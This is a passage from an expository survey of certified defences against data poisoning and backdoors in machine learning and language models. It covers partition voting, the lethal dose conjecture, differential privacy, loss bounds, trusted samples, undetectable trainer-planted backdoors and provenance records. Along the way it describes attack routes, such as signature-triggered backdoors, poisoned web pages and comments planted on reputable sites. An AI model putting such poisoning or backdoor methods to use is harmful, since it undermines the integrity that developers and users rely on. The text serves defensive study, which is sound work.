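Some defences avoid the weaknesses of filters by limiting how much any small set of documents can change a model's answers, whatever the documents contain.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data among many models so that each example reaches only one of them:

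1. Split the data into k parts that do not overlap, using a fixed rule that depends only on the content of each example.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

If the rule in step 1 assigned examples to parts by their position in a list, inserting one example would shift all the later ones and could change every part. Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the examples and the random seed within each part, so training on an unchanged part always produces the same model.

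Adding or deleting one example therefore changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap between them by 2. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer survives any

ρ = (n₁ − n₂)/2

additions and deletions, rounded down. With 1,000 models voting 700 to 200, ρ is 250, because 250 planted examples can at most produce a tie at 450 votes each. (If the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, the guarantee covers 249.) Replacing an example can change two parts, so it counts as two changes.

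The developer can calculate ρ without clean data, because the theorem applies to any two training sets. Suppose the votes of models trained on data that may contain poison give ρ = 250 for some input. If the data contain at most 250 planted examples, the same procedure would have given the same answer for that input without them.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, however rare it is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it therefore also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not cause errors in models trained on clean data. If an attacker planted 250 documents like those of Souly and colleagues, at least 750 of 1,000 models would be trained without the trigger.

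The drawback is that each model learns from a small fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many additions and deletions the vote provably withstands while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
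|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Splitting the data among more models can guarantee resistance to more poisoned examples, but only if the models still agree. On CIFAR-10, models trained on 200 images each disagreed so often that 250 of them gave a weaker guarantee than 50 better models trained on larger shares. Language models need far more data. Splitting the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used among a thousand models would give each one 260 million tokens. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 13 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

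Levine and Feizi's method loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn from all the images and only the labels need to be divided among the parts. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and, for half the test images, withstood 392 changed labels. This doesn't help with web text, because an attacker who publishes a page writes all of it.

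### From single answers to whole texts

Voting works less well for open-ended text, where many words could reasonably come next. If 250 poisoned models all choose the same word and 750 clean models split evenly among four others, each of those four gets at most 188 votes and the poisoned word wins. Changing one word also changes the context for every later word, so a guarantee for the tenth word holds only if the first nine are safe.

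*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the method by distinguishing two guarantees. Stability means the poison cannot change the text at all. Validity means it cannot produce a particular harmful word or phrase. For example, suppose 1,000 models split evenly among 20 harmless words, giving each word 50 votes. One planted example can change which of these words wins, so the output is not stable. But to make the ensemble produce a harmful word that no model chose, the attacker has to take votes from all 20 words, which requires at least 48 planted examples.

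Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a model that chooses a software tool for each request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble of these models issue a different valid tool call. The guarantee applies even when the ensemble's answer is wrong, and the ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

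Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers poison in the fine-tuning data but not in the pretraining corpus.

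Longer text is harder to protect. In a second test, Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained three kinds of model on them. With simple voting, only about the first six tokens of an answer were provably stable against one changed example, on average, and less than one token was stable against nine. The guarantee against a specific unsafe answer lasted 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example and 8 or 9 tokens with nine changed examples.

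Voting can also help when there is too much poison for any guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting made the attack less successful in every case they tested. In the case where a single model was most vulnerable, it cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. A majority vote suppresses behaviour that each model shows only some of the time. If 20 models each misbehaved independently in 40% of cases, more than half would misbehave in only about 13% of cases.

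### The lethal dose

A better defence than voting might tolerate more poison, but Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict the answer for some input, no defence can tolerate more than order N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. They assume the attacker knows the clean distribution and can add and delete examples.

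If the training set contains N/n poisoned examples, a random sample of n examples includes one of them on average, so the learner can no longer rely on getting a clean set large enough to learn from. A more formal argument again uses two clean distributions that an attacker can make identical, but these two require different answers. If their total variation distance is 1%, a learner needs at least on the order of 100 clean examples to tell them apart, and the attacker has to change 1% of the training set on average, or N/100 examples, to make them identical.

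Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple problems. Pure memorisation is the most relevant of these to rare contexts. It has m equally common inputs, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the others. A learner has to see an input before it can label it, which takes on the order of m examples. An attacker needs to change only about N/m examples, roughly the number of clean examples of the input it targets.

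Suppose an obscure fact appears in three documents of a corpus, and no other document helps a model infer it. The conjecture then implies that no defence can protect the fact against more than a few poisoned documents, however large the corpus.

A backdoor trigger may be easier to defend against, even if it never appears in clean text. When a strange phrase interrupts an article, the right continuation is usually more of the article, and a model can learn this from other documents. If a million documents are enough to learn it, a corpus of 260 million could tolerate on the order of 260 poisoned ones. The conjecture does not specify the constants that determine whether the real limit is above or below the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used.

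Partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of the conjectured limit if each part contains just enough data for the most efficient learner. A learner that needs fewer examples therefore makes the defence stronger. Wang and colleagues showed this by training on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard way to learn more from a small dataset. At about the same accuracy, this doubled the number of changes the vote withstood on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs.

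The conjecture remains unproven in general, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that it is an asymptotic claim about attacks on a known test input. Extending it to average performance requires assuming that different poisoned examples affect different test inputs independently. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a related limit for problems with d separate unknowns. If an attacker can poison a fraction η of the data, with η below about 1/d, the extra error can be at least of order √(dη) whatever the learner does, so a model that has to learn more from the same data can tolerate a smaller share of poison.

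### Limiting the influence of every example

Differential privacy offers another guarantee that does not depend on finding poison. It was designed to stop a trained model from revealing personal data, and works by adding randomness to training so that no single example has much effect on the result. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on D, and let D′ differ from D in one example. For any set S of possible models, a differentially private method satisfies

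P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^γ · P(M(D′) ∈ S),

where a smaller γ means stronger privacy. (Most papers call this parameter ε.) Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply this inequality once for each poisoned example. With k of them, the attacker can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(kγ).

Suppose S contains every model with a certain backdoor, and clean training would produce such a model once in a million runs. To keep the probability below 1%, e^(kγ) must stay below 10,000. This allows 92 poisoned examples if γ is 0.1, but only 9 if γ is 1. Protection against 250 poisoned examples requires a γ of at most about 0.037.

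The same inequality limits what the model can learn from good documents. Suppose a fact appears in only 250 documents, and a model trained without them would have a one-in-a-million chance of stating it correctly. With γ at 0.037, training on all 250 can raise that chance to at most about 1%. Limiting the influence of 250 poisoned documents this tightly therefore also prevents the model from reliably learning a fact found in only 250 genuine ones.

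A weaker form of differential privacy adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Ma and colleagues show that under this form, an attacker who alters enough examples may succeed completely. In their experiments, attacks on two private learning methods worked when they altered enough examples, but did less damage than the theory allows.

### A ceiling on the average loss

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculate the most damage any attack could do to a classifier's average performance. The attacker adds poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean ones. The defender then discards every example outside an allowed region, such as a sphere around the centre of each class, and trains on the rest.

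For a fixed model θ, the worst attack puts all the poison at the allowed point where the model's loss is highest. The total loss is then at most

U(θ) = L(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ, z), over all allowed points z,

where L(θ) is the average loss on the clean training data and ℓ(θ, z) is the loss at z. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so its total cannot exceed U(θ) for any θ we choose. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed this either. Finding the θ with the smallest U(θ) gives the tightest limit.

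This limits errors on new inputs if two assumptions hold. The dataset must be large enough that training and test losses are close, and discarding clean outliers must not change the model much. The second assumption is doubtful for data with many rare but useful examples, like those Feldman and Zhang found in ImageNet.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. When the defender knew the true class centres, no attack that added 30% poison could push the error above 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, or above 10% for telling dogs from fish. For film reviews, an attack with only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the reviews had many irrelevant features where poison could go undetected.

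A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, an attacker could then shift the centres, get more damaging examples past the filter and raise the error on handwritten digits to 40%. The guarantee also covers only average loss, which a successful backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

### What a small trusted sample can settle

None of these methods helps if most of the relevant data are bad, but a learner can still narrow down the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies the case where only a fraction α of the data is good, and α can be less than one half. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth.

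Suppose a third of a set of readings are clustered around 0, another third around 10 and the rest around 20. If only one cluster is genuine, a learner cannot tell from the readings which one it is, but it can return a list of all three centres. The list stays short because an attacker who controls two thirds of the data can create only two fake clusters as large as the real one. Bad readings close to the genuine ones can shift the centre only slightly.

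We can then pick the right answer using a few trusted data points, a setting that *Learning from Untrusted Data* calls the semi-verified model. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that there can be far fewer trusted points than dimensions.

To see why, suppose the data is Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each of 10,000 dimensions. The mean of 25 trusted points is off by about 0.2 in each coordinate, for a total error of about 20. But suppose we have a list of two candidate means that are 10 apart. To choose between them, we only need the trusted points' average position along the line joining them, which is off by about 0.2. The midpoint is 5 from either candidate, so we will practically always choose the right one. The final answer can be no more accurate than the candidates on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* notes that earlier methods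 produced only rough ones.

In a text corpus, a developer could use a small trusted sample to resolve conflicts they know about, such as using one reliable encyclopedia to choose between two common dates for a battle. But if the attacker invented a trigger, α is zero among the examples that contain it, so no list built from those examples is guaranteed to include the right continuation. A trusted sample is also unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows.

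### When the trainer is the attacker

The defences above assume that whoever trains the model is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a company that trains a classifier for a customer and hides a backdoor in it. Their example is a bank that buys a model for approving loans. An applicant who knows how to change the last few digits of the requested amount always gets approval.

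One construction adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the small details of an input form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which this model differs from one without the check, so testing more inputs does not help detect it.

A second construction works for certain simple networks and hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the network's parameters and training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can detect the tampering if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

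Someone who poisons web pages has much less control than a malicious trainer. The poison has to work through an honest training process, and it remains in the data, where the developer can look for it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that, given the success of spectral defences, poisoning is unlikely to produce a backdoor that is undetectable in their strict sense. In practice, though, those defences miss many attacks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes the two kinds of backdoor in its title. Partition aggregation and clean data offer no protection against a malicious trainer, who can ignore them.

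A customer could ask for a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself, and it would not help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. Further training on clean data may not help either, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

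The customer may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, which is the subject of *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). Suppose, for example, that each input is a string of bits, and the right answer is whether certain unknown positions contain an odd number of 1s. To get the answer for a suspicious string x, the customer picks a random string z, flips the bits of x wherever z has a 1, and asks the model about both z and the altered x. The answer for x is "odd" if the model's two answers differ and "even" if they agree.

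Each of the two strings is completely random on its own, so neither is likely to contain a rare trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, this method is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating it 11 times with new random strings and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in ten million. The method relies on a known rule that connects the right answer for one input to the right answers for others, and no such rule exists for ordinary text.

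Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to inputs to disrupt the hidden signal. The defender must know how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

### Knowing where the data came from

A developer can also keep provenance records, which show where each document came from, when it was collected and how it has changed since. If the record includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, anyone can check that the training copy matches the collected one. This check would reveal tampering after collection, such as when an attacker buys an expired web address and replaces its pages before a developer downloads them again. It would not detect poison already in a page when it was first collected.

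Records of origin can strengthen partition aggregation. Levine and Feizi's proof allows any fixed rule that assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. If each document includes its source, a developer can put all pages from one website in the same part. An attacker who owns a site with 10,000 poisoned pages controls only one vote, and the guarantee counts poisoned websites instead of poisoned documents. If investigators later find poison on a site, the developer has to retrain only one of the k models.

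A curated corpus, built from sources that people have chosen and checked, can lower the contamination rate and provide the trusted examples that other methods need. But if the corpus is large, reviewers who read only random samples will probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

Trusted sources can also contain text written by other people, such as the comments that Graf and colleagues studied. An attacker who left one comment on each of 250 reputable sites could reach up to 250 different parts of the data, and the provenance records would correctly list 250 reputable sources.
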